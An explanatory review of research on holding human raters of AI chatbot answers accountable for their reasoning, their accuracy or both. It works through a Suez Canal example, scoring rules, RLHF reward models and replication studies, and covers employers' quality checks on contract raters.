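# Process and Outcome Accountability for Human Raters of AI Outputs

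## What are raters judged on under each scheme?

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people to judge what the chatbots write. A rater reads a user's question and two or more AI-written answers, says which answer is better, and often has to explain the choice. The companies use these judgments to train and test their models. An employer can grade raters on how they reached a judgment (process accountability), on whether the judgment was right (outcome accountability), or on both, with a stated weight for each (hybrid accountability). Psychologists and management researchers have compared these schemes since the early 1990s, though mostly with people judging things other than AI answers, such as investments or political events.

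Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the Suez Canal opened, and a rater has to say which of two answers is better. Answer A gives 1869 in one plain sentence. Answer B gives 1859 in a well-written paragraph about the canal's builder. Answer A is right, because 1859 is the year digging began.

Under process accountability she submits her choice with a record of how she made it: what she looked up, which claims she checked, and how she weighed B's better prose against its date. A reviewer grades the record and ignores whether she picked A. Under outcome accountability she submits only the choice, or a probability, and nobody asks how she reached it. The employer can score a probability with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the truth. If A's date is right and she put 80% on it, she gets (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08, where 0 is perfect and 2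 is the worst possible score. With 80% on B she would have got 1.28. If nobody knows the answer yet, the employer can score her when better evidence is available.

A rater's score differs between process and outcome accountability when careful work leads to a wrong choice or a guess turns out to be right. For example, a rater who keeps a careful record but chooses wrongly might earn 80 points out of 100 for process and 0 for outcome, while one who guesses correctly and gives a weak justification might earn 10 for process and 100 for outcome.

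| The rater's work | Process score | Outcome score | Hybrid, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, and right | 80 | 100 | 90 |
| Careful, but her reference book has a misprint | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| A guess, and right | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| A guess, and wrong | 10 | 0 | 5 |

On a single question, a guesser who is right scores higher under the hybrid scheme than a careful rater who is wrong, 55 to 40. Over many questions the luck averages out. If the careful rater is right nine times in ten and the guesser half the time, their average hybrid scores are 85 and 30. When an employer scores outcomes on only a few tasks, the scores therefore depend a good deal on luck.

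In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) set up all three schemes for forecasters in a ten-month geopolitical tournament. They told the outcome group to maximise accuracy by any method and gave them Brier scores. They told the process group that their scores would depend on the quality of their forecasting process, and that bad luck on a question would not count against them. Half of the 100 process points came from behaviour: how often people forecast on each question, how many links they put in their written justifications, how many news stories they opened on the site and how many analytic comments they wrote. For the other half, trained forecasters outside the experiment read the justifications with the probabilities removed and rated how useful they were and how well they applied the training. The hybrid group's scores weighted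 process and accuracy equally.

The behavioural half of that process score depended on outcomes, because the researchers chose behaviours that had correlated with accuracy in the three previous years of the tournament. An employer with no record of which raters were right could not choose its process measures this way and would have to rely on its own idea of good method.

### Accountability with and without an explanation

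In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter about intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers break accountability into who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. The rater in the example is a contractor who answers to a reviewer, either for her choice or for the reasons behind it. She works under a written guideline and may lose the work if she is graded poorly.

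Researchers disagree about whether accountability has to include explaining oneself. One definition requires only that a person expect some audience to evaluate her decisions and to reward or punish her accordingly. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015) quotes that definition and adds that the person must also believe she might have to explain herself. Sluga's dissertation on judgment under accountability, *Hour of Judgment*, traces this condition to the original meaning of "accountability", which was about giving an account. The argument for leaving it out is that people adjust their behaviour when they expect an evaluation with consequences, even if they never have to defend themselves. Sluga keeps both a narrow definition that requires giving an account and a broad one that makes it optional.

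A rater of AI outputs who must defend her choice to a reviewer is accountable in both the broad and the narrow sense. If her bonus instead depends on her answers to test questions hidden among her tasks, she is accountable only in the broad sense.

The difference also makes the experiments harder to interpret. Sluga describes a negotiation study in which outcome-accountable participants had to write a report justifying their result. In an investment study, outcome-accountable participants were told only that their evaluation depended on how close they came to the best decision. Both conditions are called "outcome accountability". Process-accountable participants nearly always expect to explain themselves. If they do better than outcome-accountable participants like those in the investment study, the cause might be the evaluator's focus on method or just having to explain anything at all.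 Some conditions also pay a bonus and others do not.

Process and outcome conditions may also differ in how much respect they show participants, according to Patil, Vieider and Tetlock's *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (2014). Most process conditions promised an interview about how the participant had decided, which could make people feel that the researchers valued their thinking, while some outcome conditions offered only money for good results. Small changes of wording may matter too, such as "we ask that you explain" instead of "you will be required to explain". Patil and colleagues think it plausible that earlier studies treated the process groups with more respect and that this explains part of those groups' advantage. This is a conjecture, but it is a reason to check what each experiment told its participants before comparing results.

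### From checklists to open questions

Chang and colleagues describe "process accountability" as ranging from tight to loose. At the tight end, an employer specifies each step of the job, as on an assembly line. For the canal question, a rater might have to open two reference works, paste both links, mark each factual claim true or false and only then choose. At the loose end, the employer asks raters to explain their choice and reveals as little as possible about what would count as a good explanation. Chang and colleagues aimed for the middle by training forecasters in guidelines, such as looking for comparable past events, and letting them decide which guidelines suited a given question.

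The analytic standards that US intelligence agencies adopted in 2007 also cover both process and outcomes. Most of the standards Tetlock and Mellers list are about process. Analysts should describe the reliability of their sources, express uncertainty, keep evidence apart from assumption and consider alternatives. The last is an outcome standard that calls for accurate judgments, with the caveat that accuracy is sometimes hard to establish and may only be checkable in retrospect.

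Most laboratory studies of process accountability don't tell participants what good procedure is. Patil and colleagues consider this a serious limitation, because workplaces usually do. A person who doesn't know what the evaluator wants has to prepare for any objection, which tends to produce more thorough thinking than satisfying a known checklist. Participants held accountable for outcomes have often known exactly what the experimenters would compare their answers with. Sluga is less troubled by the mismatch between laboratory and workplace, since an employer could copy the laboratory version if it worked better. Both points apply to AI raters. The experiments provide little evidence about a rater who fills in a detailed form, but her employer could replace the form with an open question.

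Process accountability evaluates the human rater's reasoning. It is different from "process supervision", a method of training AI models that rewards a model for each sound step in its reasoning and not only for a correct final answer. Process supervision evaluates the model's reasoning, even when a person does the grading.

Hybrid schemes also differ in how they combine process and outcome. Tetlock and Mellers describe one in which an organisation could shift the weights on each from task to task. They also describe a financial scheme in which traders earn more for higher returns but must stay within rules on how much risk they take. Following the rules doesn't raise a trader's score, but a trader who breaks them can lose the job despite making money.

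### What happens to a rating

The choice between the two canal answers is a preference comparison, in which a rater says which of two AI responses is better. Developers use such comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that human raters prefer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual steps. Each record holds a prompt, two responses and the rater's choice. The developer uses many records to fit a reward model, a second model that gives every response a numerical score r. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the chance that raters prefer the first response is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The developer then trains the chatbot to write responses that score highly. Another method, direct preference optimisation, trains the chatbot on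 the comparisons without a reward model. If raters keep choosing fluent paragraphs with the wrong date, either method will push the chatbot towards writing them.

Outcome accountability requires a right answer to score against, and much preference work has none. Unlike the canal question, a request for a birthday poem has no right answer, and two conscientious raters may prefer different poems. A developer also cannot judge a rater by the finished chatbot. Liu and colleagues point out that the chatbot's training mixes many people's ratings and that its performance is a delayed and noisy signal of any one person's effort. They model an inattentive rater as someone who judges some comparisons carefully and picks at random on the rest. Where the population splits evenly between two responses, a careful rater and one picking at random both choose the first response half the time, so counting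 their choices cannot distinguish them.

### How employers check raters now

Raters for the largest developers produce written work as well as ratings. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, describes hundreds of contractors who review real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They read the user's prompt, summarize what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of responses. The summary and critique show an employer some of the rater's reasoning, which the rating alone barely reveals.

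One way to check raters' work is the gold question, a task whose answer the employer already knows and mixes unmarked into the ordinary ones. A gold question tests accuracy when it concerns a fact, such as one about the Suez Canal, but on a matter of taste the "known" answer is only somebody's earlier verdict, so the check measures conformity. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) drew gold questions from human preference data with the help of a reward model. A question on which nearly everyone prefers the same answer is a good test of attention, but that answer can still be wrong if nearly everyone falls for the same fluent mistake.

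Expert checking seems to have been more common than gold questions in 2025. Liu, Cai and colleagues wrote that the annotation system relied on "an honor code or some cumbersome expert-based checking", and the companion paper by Liu, Wang and colleagues calls expert checking the workhorse of quality control in the industry. In this kind of spot check, someone more senior inspects a sample of a rater's finished work. What the rater is judged on depends on what the expert does. An expert who looks up the canal's opening date judges accuracy, and one who reads the critique for signs of checking judges method. An expert who only chooses between the responses and compares that choice with the rater's judges whether the rater agrees with the expert. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that this last kind of check performs poorly on preference data, because a rater may differ from the expert for good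 reasons.

A second investigation, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), draws on leaked instructions for contractors who review other contractors' work on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. This arrangement is stricter than an honor code. But a large part of the instructions covers whether a human did the work, which a reviewer can check without judging whether the ratings are correct.

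To calculate agreement rates, the employer has several people label the same item and measures how often they match. This checks a rater's conformity with other raters instead of with a reviewer. If three raters prefer the elegant paragraph about 1859 and a fourth looks up the date and chooses differently, the fourth gets the worst agreement score. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking whether a rater's judgments are consistent with her own instead. This allows for honest differences of taste and can expose random answers, but a rater who is consistently wrong will pass.

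Time tracking judges method indirectly. Cox's sources said that reviewers treat very fast work as one sign of AI use, along with repeated words and AI-style punctuation. Raters can also be under pressure to work quickly. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by a union and an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Some of them receive an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all 160, 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. These are workers' own reports, gathered by organisations that campaign on their behalf, and they do not measure how many ratings were wrong. Still, a rater who checks two reference works on the canal is the most likely to run over the estimate, so a short estimate can penalise the method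 that a process scheme would reward.

The heaviest sanction is removal from a project, and raters most reliably incur it by breaking a rule about method. A contractor told Cox that using AI is "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Mercor, which supplies such contractors, told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. The rule applies regardless of whether the ratings were accurate. Like the traders' risk limits, it is a condition of staying in the job, and following it doesn't raise a rater's score.

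Enforcement gives raters little chance to account for their work. The leaked instructions tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern of the work rather than use AI detection tools, which the instructions describe as unreliable. They also tell reviewers not to say why they suspect someone, since that would help others avoid detection. This secrecy may well make cheating harder, but it also leaves an honest rater who writes tersely and works fast unsure what she would have to rebut. Another of Cox's sources, who had trained models for several AI companies, admitted to choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst one. A ban on AI use does not cover that behaviour, and a reviewer looking for machine-written prose has no reason to notice it. Catching it requires some check on the choices themselves.

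## Does having to defend one's reasoning improve judgment?

Experiments in the 1990s suggested that people judge better when they must defend their reasoning than when someone grades their results. Patil and colleagues list the benefits researchers have credited to process accountability: people put less money into failing projects, attach more realistic probabilities to their judgments, pay closer attention to job candidates and search more thoroughly for information. Several later attempts to repeat or extend such findings found no effect, so the case for process accountability is weaker than the list suggests. Some of its apparent advantage may also arise because outcome accountability harms judgment.

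### Giving up on a failing project

People who have chosen a project often keep funding it after it starts to fail, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. The usual explanation is self-justification, since stopping would mean admitting that the first choice was a mistake. A manager who is accountable for results may keep spending in the hope of improving them, whereas one who is accountable for her reasoning can stop and still be judged favorably if she can show that stopping made sense.

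*Deescalation strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways to get decision makers out of losing courses of action. Process accountability reduced further commitment, while outcome accountability tended to increase it. Simonson and Staw proposed that having to defend a method makes people more vigilant, though they did not measure how participants were thinking.

In *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) set out to extend the 1992 finding by testing people who were accountable for both process and outcome. They kept their materials and procedure as close to the original as possible and found no effect of accountability. They then ran a second experiment with a stronger accountability instruction than the original's and a larger sample, and again found no effect. Their results are a good reason not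 to rely on the 1992 finding.

Escalation of commitment may also be less reliable than researchers once thought. Staw's classic 1976 study found that people invest more in a failing course of action when they are personally responsible for it. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) reports an attempt to replicate this with 365 people, who instead invested more in the more promising projects. A later attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw. If participants don't escalate, an experiment will show no effect of accountability, even if accountability would help people who do.

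Some evidence from a different task is more favourable. In *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*, Moser, Wolff and Soucek analysed the decisions of 76 students who played a manager mentoring a trainee. At each of eight stages, the students saw the titles of five or six items about the trainee, most of them bad news, and could open the items before deciding whether to keep, transfer or dismiss him. Some students learned that a committee had picked the trainee. The rest learned that they had picked him themselves, and some of these also expected to explain the quality of their decisions to a panel of experts.

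Students who had picked the trainee and did not expect to explain themselves kept him longest, but the evidence that accountability caused the difference is weak. The statistical tests grouped or ranked the accountable students together with students for whom a committee had picked the trainee, so much of the result could be due to not having chosen him. The overall effect was also small, and the study had only a 45% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

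The students' reading habits provide clearer evidence. Among those who had picked the trainee, accountability cut the odds of favouring good news about him, rather than reading evenly, to about a quarter of what they were without it. This difference appeared mainly in the early stages and faded as the students kept recommitting to him. Moser and colleagues had no group that was accountable for outcomes, so their study cannot show whether process or outcome accountability is better. It does suggest that expecting to explain themselves can make people search for information more evenly, at least for a while.

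A related finding has also failed to replicate. Vieider reported in 2009 that accountability reduces loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023), in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse*, tested whether process or outcome accountability was responsible. In two experiments, neither had any effect. A third experiment followed Vieider's procedure closely with almost twice as many participants, and again there was no difference. These null results and the ones on escalation come from overlapping teams, so they are not fully independent.

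### Attaching probabilities to judgments

*Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, 1996) reports the experiments closest to what a careful AI rater does. Participants judged other people's attitudes and gave their judgments as probabilities. Such judgments can be good in two ways. A rater is well calibrated if, of all the answers she calls 70% likely to be correct, about 70% are. She discriminates well if she gives higher probabilities to correct answers than to wrong ones. If half the answers in a batch are correct and she says 50% for every one, she is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all.

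According to the summary in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017), process accountability improved calibration in one of the experiments and discrimination in another. It did not improve overall accuracy, and process-accountable participants used irrelevant information more often. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates attributed part of the difference between the schemes to outcome accountability, which they thought could raise stress enough to make people's thinking rigid.

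Sluga doubts that the outcome condition was a fair test. Only the five best performers could win a prize, which may have rewarded risk-taking. Suppose a participant thinks a statement is 70% likely to be true and the experimenters use the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). If she says 70%, she scores 0.18 when the statement is true and 0.98 when it is false, an average of 0.42. If she says 100%, she scores 0 when it is true and 2 when it is false, which is worse on average (0.60) but gives her a chance at a perfect score.

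She gets a better average score by reporting her confidence honestly. But when only the top five win, a middling score earns no more than a terrible one, and on a short test she may have a better chance of winning if she exaggerates her confidence. Her calibration would then look poor because of the prize, regardless of how accountability had affected her thinking. An employer who pays a bonus only to the highest-scoring raters would give them the same reason to exaggerate.

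Sluga also objects that Siegel-Jacobs and Yates excluded many of the outcome-accountable participants. Random assignment makes two groups comparable at the start, but removing many people from one group may make the groups differ in ways unrelated to accountability. When Sluga measured calibration in his own experiment, the result did not clearly confirm the earlier one.

Most of these studies compare process accountability with outcome accountability, but Hoffmann and colleagues compared process accountability with no added accountability. Their participants learned to estimate how toxic imaginary bugs were, on a scale from 0 to 50, from the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. Everyone made 250 practice estimates and saw the right answer after each. On 20 of these, chosen at random, people in the justification group had to explain their estimate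 well enough for someone else to reproduce it. Explanations that worked better gave them a higher chance of winning a €50 voucher.

| | People | Typical error with justification | Typical error without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some features multiplied each other's effect | 144 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| Each feature added a fixed amount | 110 | 6.2 | 5.8 |

The errors in the table are for new bugs that participants judged after practice. (The 144 people include a comparison group who only broke their estimates into parts and whose typical error was 5.7.) If anything, the people who had justified their estimates did slightly worse. In the adding task, the data were about eleven times more likely if justification didn't help than if it did. People who gave fuller reasons were not noticeably more accurate, and most of the reasons were superficial. Having to explain an estimate made people slightly less confident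 in it.

The test was mild, because participants explained fewer than one estimate in ten and never faced an interviewer. Everyone also earned money for accuracy, so even the comparison group had a reason to care about outcomes. Still, Hoffmann and colleagues suggest from these results that process-accountable people in earlier studies may have done better than outcome-accountable people because outcome accountability made judgment worse, rather than because process accountability improved it. That could also explain part of the process advantage that de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found on simple tasks in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*.

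Which explanation is right matters to an employer. If outcome accountability is what harms judgment, replacing a harsh accuracy target with a request for reasons could improve ratings, but adding the same request to a job that had no accuracy target would gain nothing.

### Judging job interviews

In *Effects of Procedure and Outcome Accountability on Interview Validity*, Brtek and Motowidlo (2002) asked people to judge job interviews and compared their judgments with supervisors' ratings of the candidates' job performance. Patil and colleagues count the study in favour of process accountability because being accountable for process made participants more attentive. They write that people rely more on intuition under outcome accountability.

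Brtek and Motowidlo told both groups to expect an interview, whereas some researchers asked only the process group for an explanation. The process group would explain its method, and the outcome group would explain why its judgments had succeeded or failed. Because both groups expected to explain something, an advantage for the process group is easier to attribute to what people had to explain.

The groups still differed in what they knew. Outcome-accountable participants heard that the researchers would compare their judgments with those of experts, who were fictitious, while process-accountable participants did not know what the researchers considered a good method. A supervisor's rating is also an imperfect standard, because it is another person's opinion, and a judge who matches it may share the supervisor's prejudices as well as her insight. The same problem arises when an employer grades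 AI raters against an expert's preferences.

### What do the experiments show when combined?

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), a meta-analysis by nursing researchers at the University of Haifa, combines the results of nine experiments that directly compared outcome and process accountability. The average difference was 0.09 standard deviations in favour of outcome accountability, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.21 in favour of outcome to 0.03 in favour of process, so neither had a reliable advantage.

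The experiments' results varied widely around the average, with some strongly favouring one scheme and some the other. About 96% of this variation reflected differences between the experiments rather than chance, and the type of task may account for part of it. The meta-analysis also leaves out several of the studies described above. It excluded Siegel-Jacobs and Yates because the necessary figures were missing, and its search ended in November 2020, before the failed replications on escalation and loss aversion appeared.

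Its table of studies contains errors too. The group sizes add up to 1,362 people, but the text gives a total of 1,080. One computer simulation has the same group sizes as an unrelated forecasting tournament, 207 and 215, and the entry for Brtek and Motowidlo lists no process-accountable participants. These may only be copying mistakes in the table, but if they were also in the calculation, the average is wrong. The safest conclusion is that neither process nor outcome accountability is better in every setting.

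### Why might explaining help?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why process accountability would improve judgment. One is that it reduces stress, because bad luck can make people fail when they answer for results but not when they answer for their method, as long as the method is defensible. This explanation fits the suggestion that outcome accountability does harm, but it fits less well with the experiments on escalation and loss aversion, in which outcome accountability had no effect.

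However, these experiments may understate the stress of a job, because students in a role-play have little to lose, while a rater could lose her income over a few wrong answers. Process accountability will reassure her only if she believes her reviewer will excuse a wrong answer she reached carefully.

Another proposal is that process accountability gives people guidance, since a standard for good method explains how to be accurate and an instruction to be accurate doesn't. Patil and colleagues give the example of a hospital, which may not be able to control whether patients recover but can learn what its staff could change by measuring which procedures they follow. This is a reasonable argument for written standards at work, but it cannot explain most of the laboratory results, because the researchers seldom told participants what a good method was. At most, the prospect of an interview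 reminded participants to think about method.

The most popular explanation is that people who expect to defend a judgment think harder about it. This fits the students who mentored a trainee, who searched more evenly when they expected to face a panel. But the people who estimated the toxicity of bugs did not change how they combined the clues. The students could choose what to read, while everyone judging a bug saw all the relevant features, so expecting to explain oneself may do more for how people gather evidence than for how they weigh it. If so, it would help AI raters more on questions where they can look something up, such as when the Suez Canal opened, than on questions where everything they need is already on the screen.

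Thinking harder can also worsen people's judgment. A reason that is easy to state may not be a good one, and people who need reasons may base them on irrelevant details. Patil and colleagues cite an experiment by Slaughter, Bagger and Li (2006) in which process accountability made people fall for the decoy effect, where adding an inferior option makes a similar but better option look more attractive.

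A rater comparing several AI answers could make the same mistake. Suppose she is choosing between a plain answer with the right date for the canal and an elegant one with the wrong date. A third answer, with the same wrong date in clumsy prose, should not affect her choice between the other two. But it gives her an easy argument for the elegant answer, which is clearly better than the clumsy one.

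### Respect and distrust

The process groups' advantage may also come from more respectful treatment, as Patil and colleagues conjecture. An instruction to "justify/defend your views" sounds accusatory, while "help us to understand why you see things as you do" sounds curious. People may also respond differently depending on whether the person asking is a sympathetic colleague, a neutral expert or a member of a rival team.

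The mentoring experiment combined accountability with other things that could affect judgment. Moser and colleagues told each accountable student to gather information carefully and weigh the arguments for each option. They also said that the panel considered that student best placed to judge the trainee's progress. The students who did not have to explain themselves got neither the advice nor the compliment. If the accountable students did better, the cause could have been the prospect of explaining themselves, the advice, the compliment or some combination.

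An experiment could separate the effect of respect from that of the accountability scheme by giving process and outcome groups the same kind of interview, with half of each group reading a respectful instruction and half a suspicious one. If respect is what matters, the tone would make a large difference and the scheme a small one. Even then, the failed replications leave less of an effect to explain.

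At work, process accountability can easily come across as distrust. A company may inspect its employees' methods because it doubts they can choose good ones. Patil and colleagues cite research in which close monitoring made people less creative, less trustworthy, and less willing to help beyond their formal duties. Reviewers on OpenAI projects who look for signs of AI use without sharing their suspicions are also checking method, but they are unlikely to make raters feel that their thinking is valued.

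Outcome accountability can convey respect if the employer presents it as confidence in the raters. A company might tell raters that it trusts them to find the right answer in their own way, so it will stop watching how they work. Process accountability can also convey respect if raters can challenge a bad rule and get a fair hearing. Patil and colleagues also recommend showing people whom their work helps, since a rule feels less arbitrary when people can see its purpose. A developer could show a rater how checking dates prevents a chatbot from misinforming students. Patil and colleagues base these recommendations on research about motivation and fairness at work, and they present the effects on accountability as hypotheses.

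Managers often choose an accountability scheme according to how much they trust the people under it. In a survey that Patil and colleagues describe, Tetlock and others (2013) found that managers who suspected employees of cutting corners preferred outcome accountability, because they thought good results were harder to fake than good procedure. Managers' politics affected whom they suspected. Liberal managers tended to want strict outcome accountability for companies' hiring decisions, and conservative managers wanted it for public school teachers.

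Evidence of cheating did not change liberals' or conservatives' minds. When liberals heard that teachers had manipulated test scores, they tended to blame the outcome scheme and favoured a switch to process accountability. Conservatives concluded from the same news that teachers needed stricter outcome accountability. When the cheats were corporate managers, the two sides swapped positions. An AI company's choice of scheme may likewise depend more on its opinion of its contractors than on evidence about which scheme produces better ratings.

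### Open questions and written guidelines

Unlike most laboratory participants, employees often know what their evaluator thinks and can adopt that view. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of accountability among managers, gives the example of an advertising agency, where research staff tend to favour numbers and creative staff favour empathy and personal judgment. In a simulated meeting about an advertisement, accountable managers leaned towards the style their own department preferred. Having to justify one's reasoning can therefore make it harder for such a group to agree, without improving anyone's judgment.

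Written guidelines make conformity even easier. Suppose a company's guideline tells raters to reward detail and context. A rater who picks the elegant answer with the wrong date for the Suez Canal can write that it gives more context, and a reviewer who checks only for compliance will approve. If the company had only asked her to explain her choice, she could not have known whether the reviewer would ask about the prose or the date, so it would have been safest to look up the date.

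Guidelines also protect employees when things go wrong, because they can say they followed the rules. Patil and colleagues warn that organisations can keep using a poor procedure for years in this way. In AI feedback work, a bad rule would push every rater towards the same mistake. Averaging answers from more raters would not remove that mistake, though it would help if each rater made different ones.

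Outcome accountability gives people a reason to depart from a rule that doesn't work. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) gave participants a simple rule for a prediction task. Participants who were accountable for accuracy were less likely to follow it, because they were looking for something better. Patil and colleagues take this as a sign that outcome accountability can encourage innovation. But people who abandon a rule may do worse, so whether this helps depends on how good the rule was.

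If an employer replaced its guideline with an open request for reasons, any benefit might not last. The mentoring experiment took about 45 minutes, and its participants never learned which explanations the panel would accept. But a rater may submit explanations to the same reviewers for months. If they keep approving comments about tone and never ask about facts, she will learn to write about tone, as she would if a guideline required it.

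## Which tasks favour which scheme?

Accountability experiments may have produced conflicting results partly because their tasks differ so much, from deciding whether to fund a failing project to judging a job interview. Psychologists have studied the effect of the task most closely with multiple-cue judgment, in which a person estimates one quantity from several clues. A rater does something similar when she gives an AI answer a single score based on its accuracy, detail, clarity and relevance.

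### Adding clues or multiplying them

Suppose a rater gives each of those four clues between 0 and 3 points. Her employer could define an answer's quality as the sum of the four numbers or as their product. Here is how each definition treats some answers about when the Suez Canal opened:

| Answer | Accuracy | Detail | Clarity | Relevance | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, right date | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
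| The same with more detail | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 24 |
| Elegant, wrong date | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| The same with more detail | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 |

A task is elemental if each clue adds its own fixed amount to the correct judgement, and configural if the meaning of one clue depends on the others. If the clues are added together, an extra point of detail raises any answer's quality by one. If they are multiplied, the same point adds 12 to the plain answer's quality and nothing to the elegant answer's, because the elegant answer gives the wrong date and more detail about it is worthless.

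People can judge by learning how much each clue matters and adding up the effects, which psychologists call cue abstraction. They can also remember similar cases and their right answers, which is called exemplar-based judgment. A rater using cue abstraction might give a response a middling score because it is clear but thin, while a rater relying on memory might give it the same score because it resembles a response that got that score last week. Cue abstraction suits elemental tasks but gives at best an approximation in configural ones. Memory can work in both, as long as similar cases have similar right answers.

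### Predicting which phones will be popular

In their 2011 paper, de Langhe and colleagues used this distinction to challenge the view that process accountability is always better. De Langhe's dissertation, *Contingencies*, includes the paper and describes the three experiments in full. Students predicted how popular simple mobile phones would be with elderly customers. In the first experiment, the phones differed in colour, shape and number of buttons, and each student made 120 predictions, seeing the phone's actual popularity after each one. The process group expected an interview in which they would justify how they made their predictions, while the outcome group expected to be evaluated only on their accuracy.

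For some students the task was elemental. A phone's popularity was E = 1 + 3a + 2b + c, plus random variation, where a, b and c stand for the three features and are each 1 or 0. For the others, popularity was 7 − ⅔(E − 4)², again plus random variation, so phones with a middling E were the most popular. Feature a raised popularity from 1 to 7 on a phone with neither of the other features, but cut it from 7 to 1 on a phone with both. Each feature's average effect was zero, so a student who learned only the average effects would have learned nothing useful.

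| Experiment | Students | Elemental task | Configural task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 131 | Process group's typical error lower by about 0.2 | No reliable difference |
| 2 | 87 | Typical error 2.46 for process, 2.73 for outcome | No reliable difference |
| 3 | 86 | Typical error 1.38 for process, 1.71 for outcome | Not tested |

In three experiments, process accountability led to more accurate predictions of popularity on all three elemental tasks. Neither scheme was better on the configural tasks, so these experiments do not support the idea that outcome accountability suits configural judgment.

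The groups may have tied on the configural task because hardly anyone learned it. A student who ignored the features and always predicted the average popularity would have had a typical error of about 2.3 in the first experiment and 3.4 in the second, even without counting the random variation. The students' actual errors averaged 2.35 and 3.41, and they improved only slightly with practice. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about people who have mastered a configural task, such as an editor who has compared essays for years.

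### Does justification make people analyse the clues?

De Langhe and his co-authors proposed that process accountability encourages cue abstraction and leaves memory unaffected. If so, process-accountable groups should do better only on tasks where adding up the cues works. In the first experiment, process-accountable students reported more systematic thinking than outcome-accountable students (3.82 against 3.54 on a five-point scale). Students who reported more systematic thinking were more accurate on the elemental task but not on the configural one.

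In the second experiment, process accountability helped students who scored lower on a test of abstract reasoning do better on the elemental task. High scorers did about equally well under either scheme, perhaps because they would have analysed the clues anyway. If raters resemble these students, an employer would gain most by asking for reasons from those who don't already work analytically.

The third experiment tested the explanation more directly. The researchers fitted two formulas to each student's predictions, one that added up the clues and one that relied on similarity to phones the student had already seen. Among students who described themselves as less analytical, the adding formula fitted the process group's predictions better than the outcome group's, while the similarity formula fitted both groups about equally well. But across all the students, De Langhe found no statistically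 significant difference between the schemes in the adding formula's fit, so the evidence that process accountability promotes cue abstraction depends on one subgroup.

The same explanation did badly when tested again in the experiments where people estimated how toxic imaginary bugs were. Having to justify estimates was expected to push people towards adding up the clues. This should have made them less accurate when the bugs' features multiplied each other's effects and more accurate when each feature added a fixed amount. In both cases, justification neither raised nor lowered the typical error.

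Having to justify their estimates also didn't change how people made them. In the multiplying experiment, a memory formula best described the estimates of most people in the comparison group. The data were several hundred times more likely if justification had no effect on people's strategies than if it changed them. In the adding experiment, most participants added up the clues whether or not they had to justify their estimates. The slight drop in confidence appeared only on the estimates that people had to explain and disappeared when they judged the next bug.

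One part of the theory held up, in that the kind of task does seem to determine which way of thinking works. When the correct answer depended on multiplying the features together, people whose estimates fitted the memory formula were more accurate than people who added the features up. It is still doubtful whether asking people for reasons changes the way they think.

The phone and bug results may differ because of pay. Everyone in the bug experiments earned money for accuracy, so those experiments tested the effect of adding occasional justification to that pay, whereas the phone experiments compared outcome accountability with process accountability. De Langhe left open whether outcome accountability would cancel the benefit of process accountability if an employer imposed both. The bug experiments suggest that an employer who already pays for accuracy gains little by occasionally asking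 for a reason.

### A weaker replication

Sluga repeated the elemental phone task at the same institution, with students from the same subject pool, after consulting one of the original researchers. The process group was again more accurate, but the difference was only about half as large as before. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out either no effect or the full original effect. Process-accountable students knew somewhat more about which features mattered. They may also have taken slightly longer over each prediction, by less than half a second.

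Sluga also gave his students the questionnaire on analytical thinking that de Langhe and his co-authors had used. His process group scored almost exactly the same as theirs, but his outcome group scored higher, so the gap between the schemes was smaller. This fits the suspicion that some of the process advantage in earlier studies came from outcome groups doing unusually badly, although two experiments are too few to establish it.

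In a second version of the task, two of the four features had no effect on popularity. Sluga found no sign that these useless features changed the comparison between the schemes. Process accountability could have done worse in this version, because Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had found that process-accountable people used irrelevant information more often. The result is mildly reassuring for AI rating, where a rater who has to explain herself might feel obliged to mention an answer's formatting even when it doesn't matter.

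### When it pays to ignore information

People do better on some tasks when they use less information. In a strategy psychologists call Take The Best, a person decides by the most reliable clue that distinguishes the options and ignores the rest. For example, a rater might compare two answers on accuracy first and, if they differ, choose the more accurate one. Sluga notes that in simulations based on real-world data, this strategy often matches or beats strategies that weigh every clue.

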